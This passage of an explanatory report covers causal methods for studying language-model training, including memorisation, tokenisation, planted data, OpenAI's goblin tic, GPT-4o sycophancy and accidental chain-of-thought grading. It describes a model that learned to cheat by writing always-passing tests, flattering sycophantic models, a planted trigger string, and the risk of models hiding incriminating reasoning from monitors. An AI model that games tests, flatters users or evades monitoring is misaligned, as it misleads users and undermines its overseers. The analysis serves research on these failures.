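Comparing models only within the same family removes many confounders and improves precision, but many training conditions can't be studied this way. For example, developers usually train all the sizes in a family on the same text, so comparing those models can't show the effect of using different data sources.

Fine-tuned versions of one base model offer more variety. Jin and colleagues asked whether improving one ability in a model, such as following instructions, also improves another, such as mathematics. The base model is a confounder because a stronger one raises both abilities. The leaderboard didn't reliably list each model's base, but the researchers could determine it for 3,360 models. They then examined how scores on six benchmarks varied among the versions of each base. For five of the eight most common bases, the scores varied along nearly the same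 three dimensions. Scores for versions of Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and the smallest Qwen2.5 followed different patterns, and analysing the whole leaderboard together would have hidden these differences.

For four of the similar bases, they fitted a model of this form:

x = Gz,  zᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ zⱼ + eᵢ

Here *x* stands for a model's six benchmark scores and *z* for three hidden abilities. The weight wᵢⱼ is the effect of ability *j* on ability *i*, and eᵢ covers everything else that changes ability *i*, such as fine-tuning aimed at it. The matrix G, which converts abilities into scores, and the pattern of arrows between abilities are the same for every base model. The weights can differ between base models, which helps the method separate the abilities. The best-fitting pattern was a chain from general problem-solving to instruction following to mathematics.

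Besides adjusting for the base model, this causal conclusion requires the relationships to be linear and the *e* terms to be at least roughly independent of each other. Someone who fine-tunes a model for mathematics may add instruction data at the same time, which would link the two abilities without either causing the other. Holding the base model fixed also holds its pretraining fixed, so this design can't test the effect of a pretraining source.

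Mixed-effects models keep all the families in one regression. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, used one to study how well mathematical ability carries over between languages. They chose open models in a grid of families and sizes and tested them on 100 types of school mathematics problem in 15 languages. In simplified form, their regression is

log-odds of a correct answer = βx + u(family) + u(model) + u(language) + u(problem)

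where *x* contains measured features such as model size, and each *u* is a random effect, an offset that the regression assumes comes from a bell curve centred on zero. The family offset absorbs what related models have in common, so a family with many models doesn't count as many independent observations. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of size multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about six. Enevoldsen and colleagues give the coefficient as 1.77 in some places and 1.88 in another.

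Random effects handle the sample size better than they handle confounding, because the regression assumes that the family offsets are unrelated to the features in *x*. If the most skilled developers also trained the largest models, the coefficient for size would include some of the benefit of their skill. Giving each family its own unrestricted constant avoids this assumption, but then only comparisons within families contribute to the estimate.

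Differences between model families also make it hard to isolate the effect of data sources. Enevoldsen and colleagues found that English had a larger lead over other languages in families with more English pretraining text. The lead was −21 points for Apertus (about 40% English), 7 for EuroLLM (50%), 42 for OLMo 2 and 25 for OLMo 3 (both 90%). They don't attribute this pattern to the English text, because the families also differ in their later training and their age. The largest Apertus model also scored only 23% in English, compared with the 75% expected from its size, so the negative figure may reflect some other problem with that model.

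### Negative controls and the E-value

A negative control is a comparison in which the training condition should have no effect but the suspected confounders still should. Suppose a survey finds that models trained on licensed books invent fewer citations, even after adjusting for compute. The books are unlikely to improve arithmetic, so if these models also make fewer arithmetic errors, the adjustment has probably missed a confounder, such as how careful the developers were. The cloze tests played a similar role in the study of newer and older models, because if the newer models were better in general, they should have done better in that format too.

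Finding a good control is difficult. The test would miss a confounder that affects citations but not arithmetic, and it would wrongly indicate confounding if the books do improve arithmetic.

Sensitivity analysis can put a number on the confounding that would explain a result. Suppose a behaviour appears in 20% of models with a condition and 10% of models without it, a risk ratio of 2. If a confounder is *a* times as common among the models with the condition and multiplies the rate of the behaviour by *b*, it can inflate the risk ratio by a factor of at most

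ab / (a + b − 1).

The E-value is the strength required when *a* and *b* are equal. Setting E² / (2E − 1) equal to the observed risk ratio RR and solving for E gives

E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1)).

For a risk ratio of 2, the E-value is 2 + √2 ≈ 3.41. A confounder could explain the whole result if it were 3.41 times as common among models with the condition as among those without it, and made the behaviour 3.41 times as frequent. If it only tripled the behaviour's frequency, it would have to be four times as common. Researchers can also apply the formula to the lower end of the confidence interval. If that is 1.2, a confounder with both ratios at 1.69 would be enough to make the result compatible with no effect.

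An E-value of 3.41 is less reassuring in a survey of released models than it might be in a study of diet, because new features tend to arrive together. If 18 of 20 models with a condition date from after 2023, compared with 2 of 20 without it, recent models are nine times as common among models with the condition. Any consequence of being recent that made the behaviour about 2.3 times as likely could then account for a risk ratio of 2. The E-value also covers only confounding, not selection into release, and the confidence interval has to reflect the effective sample size before the formula is applied to it.

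### Effects that confounders hide

The same distortions can also hide a real effect. If a data source lowered MMLU scores by 7 points but only newer models used it, their extra practice at multiple choice would offset the loss and the source would look harmless. Poor tuning can hide the benefit of a better optimiser. Wen and colleagues found that Kron, another alternative to AdamW, outperformed AdamW only with a weight decay of about 0.5, so a researcher who used the conventional value of 0.1 could have concluded that it had no advantage. Methods whose benefit grows with compute may look useless in a survey of small models.

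Ignoring shared ancestry makes null results look stronger than they are. Suppose 7 of the 15 families in the earlier example were trained under a given condition and 8 were not, and the two groups show the same average rate of a behaviour. Treating the 90 models as unrelated gives a 95% interval of about plus or minus 4 points, which seems to rule out an effect of 5 points. Accounting for the families widens the interval to about plus or minus 10 points, so an effect of 5 points remains possible.

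The E-value formula also works for null results if RR is replaced by the claimed risk ratio divided by the observed one. If a condition is claimed to double a behaviour but the surveyed rates are equal, the hidden confounder again needs a strength of 3.41. It must now act in the opposite direction, for example by being more common among models without the condition and making the behaviour more frequent. In the invented survey where both groups averaged 25%, small models were three times as common without the condition and, among models without it, showed the behaviour three times as often as large ones. This was enough to hide an increase from 15% to 25%.

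## Evidence from variation inside one training run

Two documents in the same training run share a developer, budget and release date, so these can't confound a comparison between them. A single run also allows many such comparisons. One version of Pythia's training text contains about 100 million sequences of roughly 2,000 tokens each, and Pythia's developers held back further text for testing.

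The units can also be word pieces or facts. The researcher compares how the finished model handles units that were treated during training with how it handles units that were not. The two groups may differ in other ways, since developers don't choose word pieces for a vocabulary at random. Each of the following observational designs therefore replaces the assumption of exchangeability with one that is easier to defend.

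### Memorisation and difference-in-differences

A model usually predicts a document better after training on it. To measure this memorisation, a researcher could compare how well the finished model predicts training documents and held-out ones. This works if both groups are random samples of the same text. But developers sometimes remove duplicates only from the training text, and one group may then be easier to predict even without memorisation.

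Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used a method from economics called difference-in-differences, which subtracts any such head start:

effect = [Y_c(g) − Y_{g−1}(g)] − [Y_c(∞) − Y_{g−1}(∞)]

Y is the average log-probability that the model gives to a group of documents, so a higher value means better prediction. The model trains on the first group at step g, and c is a later checkpoint. The symbol ∞ marks the held-out group, on which the model never trains. Here is an invented example:

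| Group | Just before step g | At checkpoint c | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on at step g | −3.00 | −2.80 | +0.20 |
| Held out | −3.10 | −2.95 | +0.15 |

The model improves on the held-out documents too, because it is learning English in general. Subtracting that improvement leaves an effect of 0.05. Comparing only the final scores would have given 0.15, but 0.10 of that difference already existed at the start.

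The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without training on the first group, the model would have improved on it as much as on the held-out group, even if one group is harder than the other. A researcher can check whether the trends were parallel before step g, but not whether they would have stayed parallel. Duplicates could break the assumption. If held-out passages also occur in the training data, the model improves on them whenever it trains on a copy, which makes the held-out trend too steep and the estimate of memorisation too low. The method also assumes that training on a document has no effect before it happens, which is hard to doubt here.

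Lesci and colleagues applied the method to six Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They sampled 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones, and scored them at 96 checkpoints during the first pass through the data. Because the checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, the researchers treated all the sequences used for training between two checkpoints as one group.

Larger models memorised more and forgot less. In all sizes, much of the effect faded after the model began training on other text, and it levelled off after about 25,000 steps. At the end of the first pass, memorisation was strongest for the documents the model had trained on last. The pattern of memorisation in the 12-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.80 with the pattern in the 410-million model, but at only 0.24 with that in the 70-million model. Pythia's developers had earlier found that a document's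 position in training made no difference to memorisation. Lesci and colleagues suspect that the results differ because the two studies measured memorisation differently and used different statistical methods.

They also conclude that the learning rate helps to determine memorisation. Documents had a stronger immediate effect when the rate was high, but the effect of documents from the end of training, when the rate was low, faded less. They attribute this to large weight adjustments overwriting what the model learned before. That is plausible, but the learning rate followed a fixed schedule and changed only as training progressed, so the late documents also had less text after them that could displace them. Separating the two explanations would require runs with different schedules. The finding about model size likewise rests on six models, however many documents the researchers scored in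 each.

### Tokenisation and regression discontinuity

Before training, a program called a tokeniser splits the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. If "hello" is in the vocabulary, it becomes one piece. Otherwise it might become "he" and "llo", and the model has to predict both. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much including a string in the vocabulary changes the probability that the model gives to the same characters.

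Tokenisers select common strings, so comparing all strings inside the vocabulary with all those outside it would be misleading. Strings near the cutoff allow a fairer comparison, because the usual algorithms add pieces one at a time. Byte-pair encoding, for example, starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new piece. It stops when the vocabulary reaches a size the developer chose in advance, such as 32,000. The 31,990th piece is then included and the 32,010th is left out, even though they are almost equally common and the developer did not choose the cutoff with either in mind.

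A regression discontinuity design compares units on either side of such a cutoff. The researchers first ran the tokeniser's algorithm past the cutoff to find out which pieces it would have added next. They then trained a model with the normal vocabulary and calculated the average log-probability it gave to each string in a window of 5,000 around the cutoff. Finally, they fitted

Y = f(rank) + ψW

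where Y is that log-probability, f is a straight line, and W is 1 for strings in the vocabulary and 0 for the rest. The line absorbs the gradual change from more common to less common strings, and ψ is the jump at the cutoff. The jump measures the effect of inclusion if the average log-probability would otherwise have changed smoothly with rank.

In a model with 57 million parameters, strings just inside the vocabulary had an average log-probability of −7.72, compared with −10.60 for strings just outside it. The difference of 2.88 means that including a string in the vocabulary made it more than 17 times as probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the difference was about 1, or a factor of 2.7. The estimate was unstable with fewer than 500 strings but stable with at least 1,000 on each side. Fitting more flexible curves instead of a straight line gave similar results.

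In the small model, the effect of tokenisation on a word's probability fell sharply in the first 2,000 steps and then slowly grew. In the larger models it did not seem to decline. One might have expected it to shrink as the models learned, because a perfect model would give "hello" the same probability however the tokeniser split it.

Strictly, the estimate applies only to strings near the cutoff, which are fairly rare. The effect on a very common word could differ, although Lesci and colleagues argue that the nearly flat trend on either side of the cutoff allows some extrapolation. The design also requires knowing which pieces the tokeniser would have added next. Developers seldom publish this, even for open models, so the researchers had to train their own models.

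### Word counts and factual answers

Many training conditions have no convenient cutoff, so researchers have to adjust for confounders instead. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) did this in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, an early study of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They wanted to know whether BERT completes a sentence such as "Barack Obama was born in ___" from knowledge of the fact or just picks the place that most often occurs near the name.

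They drew a causal diagram of how facts, sentences and word counts influence the model's answer, and used it to decide which variables to adjust for. They then compared answers within each level of the confounders and averaged over the levels, as in Dupré's formula.

Elazar and colleagues tested the effect of word counts by comparing the word that appears most often with a subject to the word that appears second most often. In the training text, for example, the browser Safari appears with Apple in 269 sentences and with Google in 256. The researchers sorted such counts into five bands and adjusted for the band. They also included sentences with a different meaning, such as "Safari was sold to ___". Apple is unlikely to be the right answer there, so a model that still answered "Apple" would not be using the sentence's meaning.

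One study covered 32 models, including 25 copies of the smaller version of BERT trained with different random seeds. The smaller BERT gave the most frequent companion word 18.5 percentage points more often than the alternative, and the larger BERT gave it 19.8 points more often. Having seen the exact sentence in training made much less difference: 3.0 points for the smaller version and 4.1 for the larger.

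The first figure is the difference between how often BERT gives two answers. Elazar and colleagues interpret it as the share of BERT's answers that are based on the most frequent companion word, but it does not show how BERT arrived at either answer. Hidden confounding is a larger problem. A model asked where the physicist Enrico Fermi was born might guess Rome because the name sounds Italian. Italian names also appear in the same sentences as Rome more often than other names do, so the counts would predict the answer even if the model had never used the count for Fermi. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out unobserved confounders, and they left sensitivity analysis to later work. Their estimate is therefore weaker evidence than the jump at a vocabulary cutoff, where the tokeniser's procedure makes the groups similar.

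### Planting data on purpose

Researchers who control a training run can decide what goes into it. If they write a thousand texts and randomly select 500 for training, the other 500 form a fair control group without any assumption about trends or cutoffs. König and colleagues describe privacy audits that do this with planted texts called canaries. The canaries can change the model they are meant to test, and in one case accuracy fell by up to 5%.

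In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) conducted ten experiments within a single training run. They retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open language model, on 210 billion tokens of text. The experiments changed 3.7 billion of those tokens, or 1.8%, mostly by replacing ordinary text at random points. The run took 15 days on eight H100 chips, and ten such runs would have taken 150 days on the same machine.

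In one experiment, the researchers planted the answers to benchmark questions in the training data. The model's accuracy rose by about one percentage point on questions planted four times and by 19 points on questions planted 144 times. In another, they planted conversations in which a repetition of the user's message followed an unusual string of characters. The finished model repeated users' messages far more often when the string appeared. A third experiment added texts about invented people and events. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured how well the model had learned the invented facts and adjusted how often they appeared in later training text. By the end, the model answered 25% of questions about these facts correctly.

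Some experiments used the original OLMo 2 model at the same point in training as the comparison. It had the same architecture and starting weights, and was trained on the same text in the same order, apart from the planted data. This makes it a better control than any other released model, although each side has only one run.

Sharing a run creates a new problem, because one experiment could change the result of another. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested for this before the main run:

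1. Take a partly trained copy of the original model.
2. Train it for 100 more steps, with the data of one experiment making up about 1% of the text.
3. Measure the outcomes of all the experiments, not only the one whose data was added.
4. Repeat for each experiment, and once with all the data together.

If the planting works, each experiment's data affects its own outcome, so the informative results are the effects on the other experiments' outcomes. These were all small and statistically insignificant. To check that the test could find a problem, the researchers also applied it to ten ordinary benchmarks. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points.

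In the main run, five of the ten experiments repeated earlier studies that had used separate runs, and all five reached the same conclusions. On 10,000 benchmark questions not used in the experiments, the model scored 55.15%, compared with 55.51% for the original model.

This evidence does not rule out weaker or slower disturbances. The test lasted 100 steps and the main run 100,000, so the test could have missed an interaction that builds up gradually. The five repeated studies agreed with the originals in their general findings, but they could have done so even if the size of an effect had changed moderately. The test also could not cover one experiment, which required keeping certain texts out of training from beginning to end, because the partly trained model had already been trained on those texts. Leaving them out for 100 steps would not have removed what it had learned.

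### Interference

The designs in this section share an assumption that statisticians call no interference. It can be written as

Y_i(a₁, …, a_n) = Y_i(a_i)

where a_i is the treatment of unit i and Y_i is its outcome. On the left, the outcome may depend on what happened to all n units. The equation states that only the unit's own treatment matters. In a training run this is never exactly true, because every document adjusts the same weights. König and colleagues note that researchers have discussed this problem much less than exchangeability.

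Suppose a researcher plants the answers to one science benchmark, ARC-Easy, and uses another, ARC-Challenge, as the untreated comparison. If the planted answers raise accuracy by 20 points on ARC-Easy and by 6.2 points on ARC-Challenge, the difference is only 13.8 points, which understates the effect on ARC-Easy. Interference can also exaggerate an effect, for example if learning the planted text makes a small model forget other text.

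With more spillover, a comparison between topics can miss the effect entirely. Suppose a developer adds 10,000 conversations in which an assistant flatters the user, each on a randomly chosen topic. The model might learn to flatter users on every topic, so that its rate of flattery rises from 5% to 30% on both the chosen topics and the others. Comparing the two groups of topics would show no difference, even though the conversations had raised flattery by 25 percentage points. Only a comparison with another run could reveal that increase.

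Interference matters less when estimating the effect of a single document. Leaving out one sequence in 100 million would hardly change the model's predictions of the others, so those predictions still show roughly what would have happened without it. Near-copies are the main exception. In one of Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiments, the model completed 74.4% of a set of passages word for word although those exact passages were never in its training data, presumably because it had learned them from similar text. Using such passages as untreated controls would make training on exact copies appear to have almost no effect on memorisation.

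Adding one word piece to a vocabulary of 32,000 leaves nearly everything else unchanged, but doubling the vocabulary changes how the tokeniser splits much of the text. The jump at the cutoff may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of doubling. Lesci and colleagues suggest that developers could take a large jump as a sign that a bigger vocabulary would help, but that claim is about whole runs and needs to be tested by comparing them.

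### What a null result can refute

Lesci and colleagues found no lasting memorisation in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. In the larger models, many early groups of documents had no statistically significant effect left by the end of the first pass. If the confidence interval is narrow enough, such a result contradicts the claim that documents the model trained on only once, early in that run, leave on average a lasting trace above a stated size.

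An average effect near zero is compatible with strong memorisation of a few documents. If one document in a thousand gained 10 units of log-probability and the rest gained nothing, the average would be 0.01. That average is irrelevant to a person whose medical record is the one document, and the design cannot measure memorisation of a single document.

The null result also applies only to the amount of exposure in the study. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's run, four copies of a benchmark question had almost no effect, but 144 copies had a large effect. The null result may not apply to other models either. When the researchers repeated their experiments with models of four sizes, planted benchmark answers had a greater effect on larger models, and planted mathematics problems produced a reasoning ability only in models with at least 546 million parameters. A confidence interval calculated from thousands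 of documents does not account for variation between training runs or recipes.

Comparisons within one training run cannot test claims about a condition that covers the whole run, such as its architecture, learning-rate schedule or reward signals. They can test only some effects of a data source. Comparing documents from a source with held-out documents from the same source can show whether the model memorised the ones it was trained on, but not whether the source made the model ruder or more truthful in general, because such a change would affect its answers about both sets. For example, if OpenAI had compared the model's replies to conversations used for the nerdy-style reward with its replies to similar conversations it had left out, it might have found that both mentioned goblins equally often. The reward could still have caused all the mentions.

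## Evidence from deployed models: the spread of creature words

Some habits of a language model are noticeable only across thousands of conversations, so usage records are often the first evidence of them. OpenAI's goblin investigation began this way. In November 2025, after users complained that the newly released GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, the company checked ChatGPT's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

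Such a rise does not always mean that a model has a new habit, because longer answers give any phrase more chances to appear (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Verbal tics in frontier language models*). Longer answers alone can't explain the rise in "goblin", as they would have raised both words by about the same proportion. Wu, Li and colleagues also recommend counting separately the answers in which a phrase serves no purpose. This distinction matters for creature words, since OpenAI later found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

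Mentions rose much further with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI compared them by personality. A personality is a style that users can select, and ChatGPT applies it by adding instructions to the conversation. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Its rate per response, relative to the rate elsewhere, was therefore

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78.

PC Gamer reported the changes in goblin mentions between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4:

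| Personality | Change |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | Fell |

### Four explanations for the goblins

OpenAI rejected the explanation that goblins had become more popular in the text that models learn from, because a general trend should have affected all personalities more evenly. The falls under Efficient and Professional support that argument. But a trend could also show up mainly where the instructions invite playful language, so the uneven spread is only weak evidence against a general trend.

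The Nerdy instructions alone, rather than training, might have produced the goblin mentions. They tell the model to be playful and to acknowledge the strangeness of the world, although the published part does not mention creatures. They probably explain much of the 78-fold difference between personalities, but not why GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins about 40 times as often as GPT-5.2 under this personality, assuming the figures are rates rather than totals and OpenAI had not rewritten the instructions.

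People who choose a nerdy chatbot may also talk more about fantasy games, where goblins are common. Under the formula behind the E-value, to explain the difference, such conversations would have to be at least 78 times as common among Nerdy users as among everyone else, even if they produced almost all the mentions of goblins. For example, fantasy games would have to come up in 78% of Nerdy conversations and only 1% of others. This self-selection therefore can't plausibly explain most of the difference.

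The remaining explanation is the reward signal for the Nerdy style, which scored the model's own answers during the reinforcement learning stage of training. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to score answers with either word higher. Because the comparison was between answers to the same task, differences between users or topics can't explain this result.

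OpenAI did not publish the number of datasets, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21 (16 out of 21). If the reward tended to score answers with and without creature words alike, and the datasets were independent, it would favour creature words in at least 16 of 21 datasets about 1.3% of the time. The result is weaker evidence if OpenAI searched through many reward signals. If it searched through 20, the chance that at least one would reach 16 is about 24%. However, OpenAI already had a reason to suspect training for personalities, because uses of "goblin" were concentrated in the Nerdy personality.

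Answers that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, so the audit does not show that the word itself earned the higher score. OpenAI could test this by replacing the word in a sample of answers and rescoring them. The answer matters little for the claim about training, because reinforcement learning also strengthens features that accompany whatever earned the score.

### Whether the habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality

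The reward applied only to training conversations with the Nerdy instructions, yet the model also mentioned goblins without them. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions during training with and without the instructions, and both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, the rate might have risen from 10 to 50 per thousand answers with the instructions and from 0.2 to 1 without them. Users' choices can't explain this rise, because users do not choose the personality in training samples, and the instructions can't explain it in samples that did not include them.

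OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to other conversations. Mentions would also rise both with and without the Nerdy instructions if the two increases had a shared cause, such as another reward signal that favoured creature metaphors in all conversations. The audit makes this less likely, since the Nerdy reward stood out, but OpenAI published no figures for the other signals.

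The deployment figures fit a proportional rise less well. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions rose about 40-fold under Nerdy but only 64% under Default. Legitimate mentions, such as those in conversations about fantasy games, could hide a larger rise in the tic under Default. But for the tic to have risen 40-fold there too, it would have to account for less than 2% of Default mentions in GPT-5.2. The comparison is not exact, because the training figures come from within a run and the deployment figures compare two released models.

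In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of transfer in two open models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on answers that mention goblins, with the same instructions throughout each training run, and then measured how often goblins appeared under those and other instructions. Models trained with a persona mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers with that persona but only 0.4% of answers with other instructions, averaged over three personas. The difference was similar, at 61.9 percentage points, when the persona was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy instructions.

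The result changed when the model had first been trained to mention goblins without special instructions. This first stage alone produced goblins in 46.4% of answers outside the persona. Training with the persona then raised that rate to 68.0%, almost as high as the 72.8% with the persona. A habit learned under one personality therefore doesn't automatically spread, but it can if the model already has the habit elsewhere. ChatGPT's models had been mentioning goblins since at least GPT-5.1, so they may already have had the habit outside the persona.

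Zhao and colleagues taught the goblin habit through examples, whereas OpenAI's explanation concerns a reward. In another experiment they did use rewards, training a model with instructions to act as an expert programmer on tasks where it could earn full marks by writing its own test that always passed. Afterwards it cheated in 49.8% of answers with those instructions, 41.8% with no instructions and 53.6% with instructions not to cheat. This shows that a rewarded behaviour can spread beyond the instructions used in training. However, the programmer instructions are closer to a chatbot's ordinary role than the Nerdy ones, so the cheating probably spread more easily. In the fine-tuning experiments, behaviours generally spread less when the model's internal activity under the training instructions differed more from its activity without them.

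### Effects of training and effects of use

When OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell without retraining. ChatGPT's overall rate of goblin mentions is an average over personalities, weighted by use. Retiring a personality changes the weights but not how the model behaves under any given instructions. If former Nerdy users then saw goblin mentions as often as everyone else, total mentions would fall by 1 − 33.3/97.5, or about 66%. That fall would occur whether the Nerdy goblins came from the reward or from the instructions, so it isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

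GPT-5.5 provides better evidence because it never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did with that personality turned off. Neither the Nerdy instructions nor the users who selected them can explain this increase. It fits the reward explanation, because GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI had identified the cause. But OpenAI also found many creature words in the example conversations used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. Such examples can include earlier models' answers, so GPT-5.5 may have learned to mention goblins from them, from a reward in its own training, or from both.

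Usage records from Codex may understate how often GPT-5.5 would otherwise mention goblins, because OpenAI added an instruction telling the model to avoid mentioning creatures unless they were relevant. According to Gizmodo, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without it. Anyone could use the command to run the same tasks with and without the instruction, but this would measure the effect of the instruction, not of the reward.

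To fix the problem, OpenAI removed the reward and also filtered creature words out of the training data. If later models mention fewer goblins, the decline won't show how much each change contributed. OpenAI hasn't published a run with only the reward removed. It could probably start one from a checkpoint saved before reinforcement learning, without repeating the earlier training.

The reward also may not explain how the habit began. Gizmodo reported in spring 2026 that some users had noticed creature words for at least a year, in which case the habit would have begun months before GPT-5.1. OpenAI acknowledges that the pattern may have started earlier. Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model writes itself, so some answers must already have contained the word "goblin" before the reward could make it more common. The evidence that the reward amplified the habit is stronger than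 the evidence that it created it.

Only OpenAI has the usage records, reward scores and training samples, so outsiders can't check most of this, including whether another reward signal fitted the pattern nearly as well. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's figures are wrong, but press reports such as The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* repeat them without adding independent measurements. Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements of verbal tics in the newest models, and note that users' reports can't isolate a cause in training.

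### When users choose the model

Many services let users choose between models as well as personalities, so comparisons of models from usage logs can be confounded by factors that affect both the user's choice and the outcome being measured. In an example from *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026), a reader who likes concise summaries may choose a model known for them and also rate its summaries more favourably. In programming, the difficulty of a project can affect both which assistant a developer uses and whether the assistant's code works.

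Jin and Syrgkanis propose combining two other sources of evidence. The researcher first gives every model the same stored prompts, which shows what each would have written regardless of who chose it. The researcher then needs fair scores for those answers, which come from a small experiment that assigns models to users at random. The value of model *a* for prompt *x* is

q(x, a) = average of r(x, m) over the answers *m* that model *a* writes to *x*,

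where r(x, m) is the average score in the randomised experiment for answer *m* to prompt *x*. They prove that, under their assumptions, these two sources are enough to compare the models. The logs can make the estimate more precise, but they are not what makes the comparison fair.

They tested several ways of using the logs, with simulated users and news summaries by 20 models. They measured regret, the average loss in quality from recommending a model other than the best one for each article. With 20 randomised ratings, one method that added 2,000 log entries reduced regret from 0.0170 to 0.0128. With 200 randomised ratings, regret was 0.0121 without logs and still 0.0128 with them. In this test, logs were useful mainly when experimental data was scarce.

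The method assumes that users affect an answer only through the recorded prompt. This assumption fails in longer conversations, where a user's reaction to one answer affects the next. The method also assumes that the randomised experiment includes answers like those the researcher wants to score.

Replaying stored prompts would separate some of the explanations, because counting mentions of goblins requires no user ratings. Running the same messages through GPT-5.4 with and without the Nerdy instructions would measure the instructions' effect without the influence of users' choices. Running them through both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 would rule out the effects of changes in who uses ChatGPT and what they ask, but the difference between the models would still reflect everything OpenAI changed in training.

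### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

An experiment that randomly assigns users also fails to reveal a problem if it measures the wrong outcome. The update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had generally done well on offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, before its release. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the favourable user data.

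None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The A/B test recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. A more helpful model could improve these results, but so could one that flattered people more, so a favourable result was no evidence against sycophancy. Wu and colleagues describe experiments with 2,405 participants in which advice that validated participants' behaviour made them less willing to accept responsibility or repair a conflict, yet they rated the validating assistants more highly.

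OpenAI's explanation of the cause changed within days. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer account on 2 May listed several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

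Testing changes separately cannot reveal an effect that depends on their combination. Suppose a model flatters users in 5% of answers, any one of three changes raises this to 6%, and all three together raise it to 30%. The separate effects add up to 3 percentage points, but the full increase is 25. The other 22 points could come from one pair of changes or from all three acting together, and finding out which would require testing each pair. Removing any one of the changes might also prevent most of the increase. Each change would then be a cause of most of the increase, so it would make no sense to divide the increase into shares that add up to 100%.

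OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the previous model the next day. It reported that the restored model gave more balanced answers. This supports the claim that the update as a whole caused the problem, although OpenAI published no rates of sycophancy for the two versions. The reversal does not show whether the user ratings were responsible. To test that, OpenAI would have to retrain the updated model without the new reward signal from those ratings but with all the other changes.

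## A reported absence of effect: graders that saw the model's reasoning

In another case, OpenAI did repeat some of its training, to test whether a mistake had affected its models. Many of its models write a chain of thought before they answer, and OpenAI uses other models to check that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. If rewards in reinforcement learning depend on what the reasoning contains, a model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts and still misbehave. OpenAI therefore has a policy against grading the chain of thought. In May 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally graded the chain of thought in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the mini versions of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4.

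The graders were language models that read the record of a training episode (one attempt at a task) and gave it a score that helped set the reward. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, graders that could see the chain of thought scored 1.5% of episodes. OpenAI reported no clear reduction in monitorability (how well a reader of the reasoning can detect misbehaviour), but said it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

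In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI. He judges that the evidence removes 80% of the extra concern about deploying these models that the news would otherwise have raised. Whether that estimate is about right depends on how OpenAI measured monitorability and which effects the measurements could have missed.

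### How the monitorability score works

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. In each, a second language model, the monitor, tries to predict something about a model's behaviour. Intervention tests change the model's situation, for example by adding a hint to a question, and the monitor has to find evidence in the reasoning that the hint affected the answer. Process tests use problems with only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In outcome-property tests, the monitor has to predict something that researchers can check separately, such as whether a program cheats.

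The score, g-mean², is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also defines it. A monitor that flags 90% of real cases and leaves 80% of the others unflagged scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that flags at random half the time scores 0.25.

Intervention tests are harder to score because, as *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out, whether the hint changed an answer is a counterfactual question, while researchers have only observed answers to calculate the score from. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, start from two rates:

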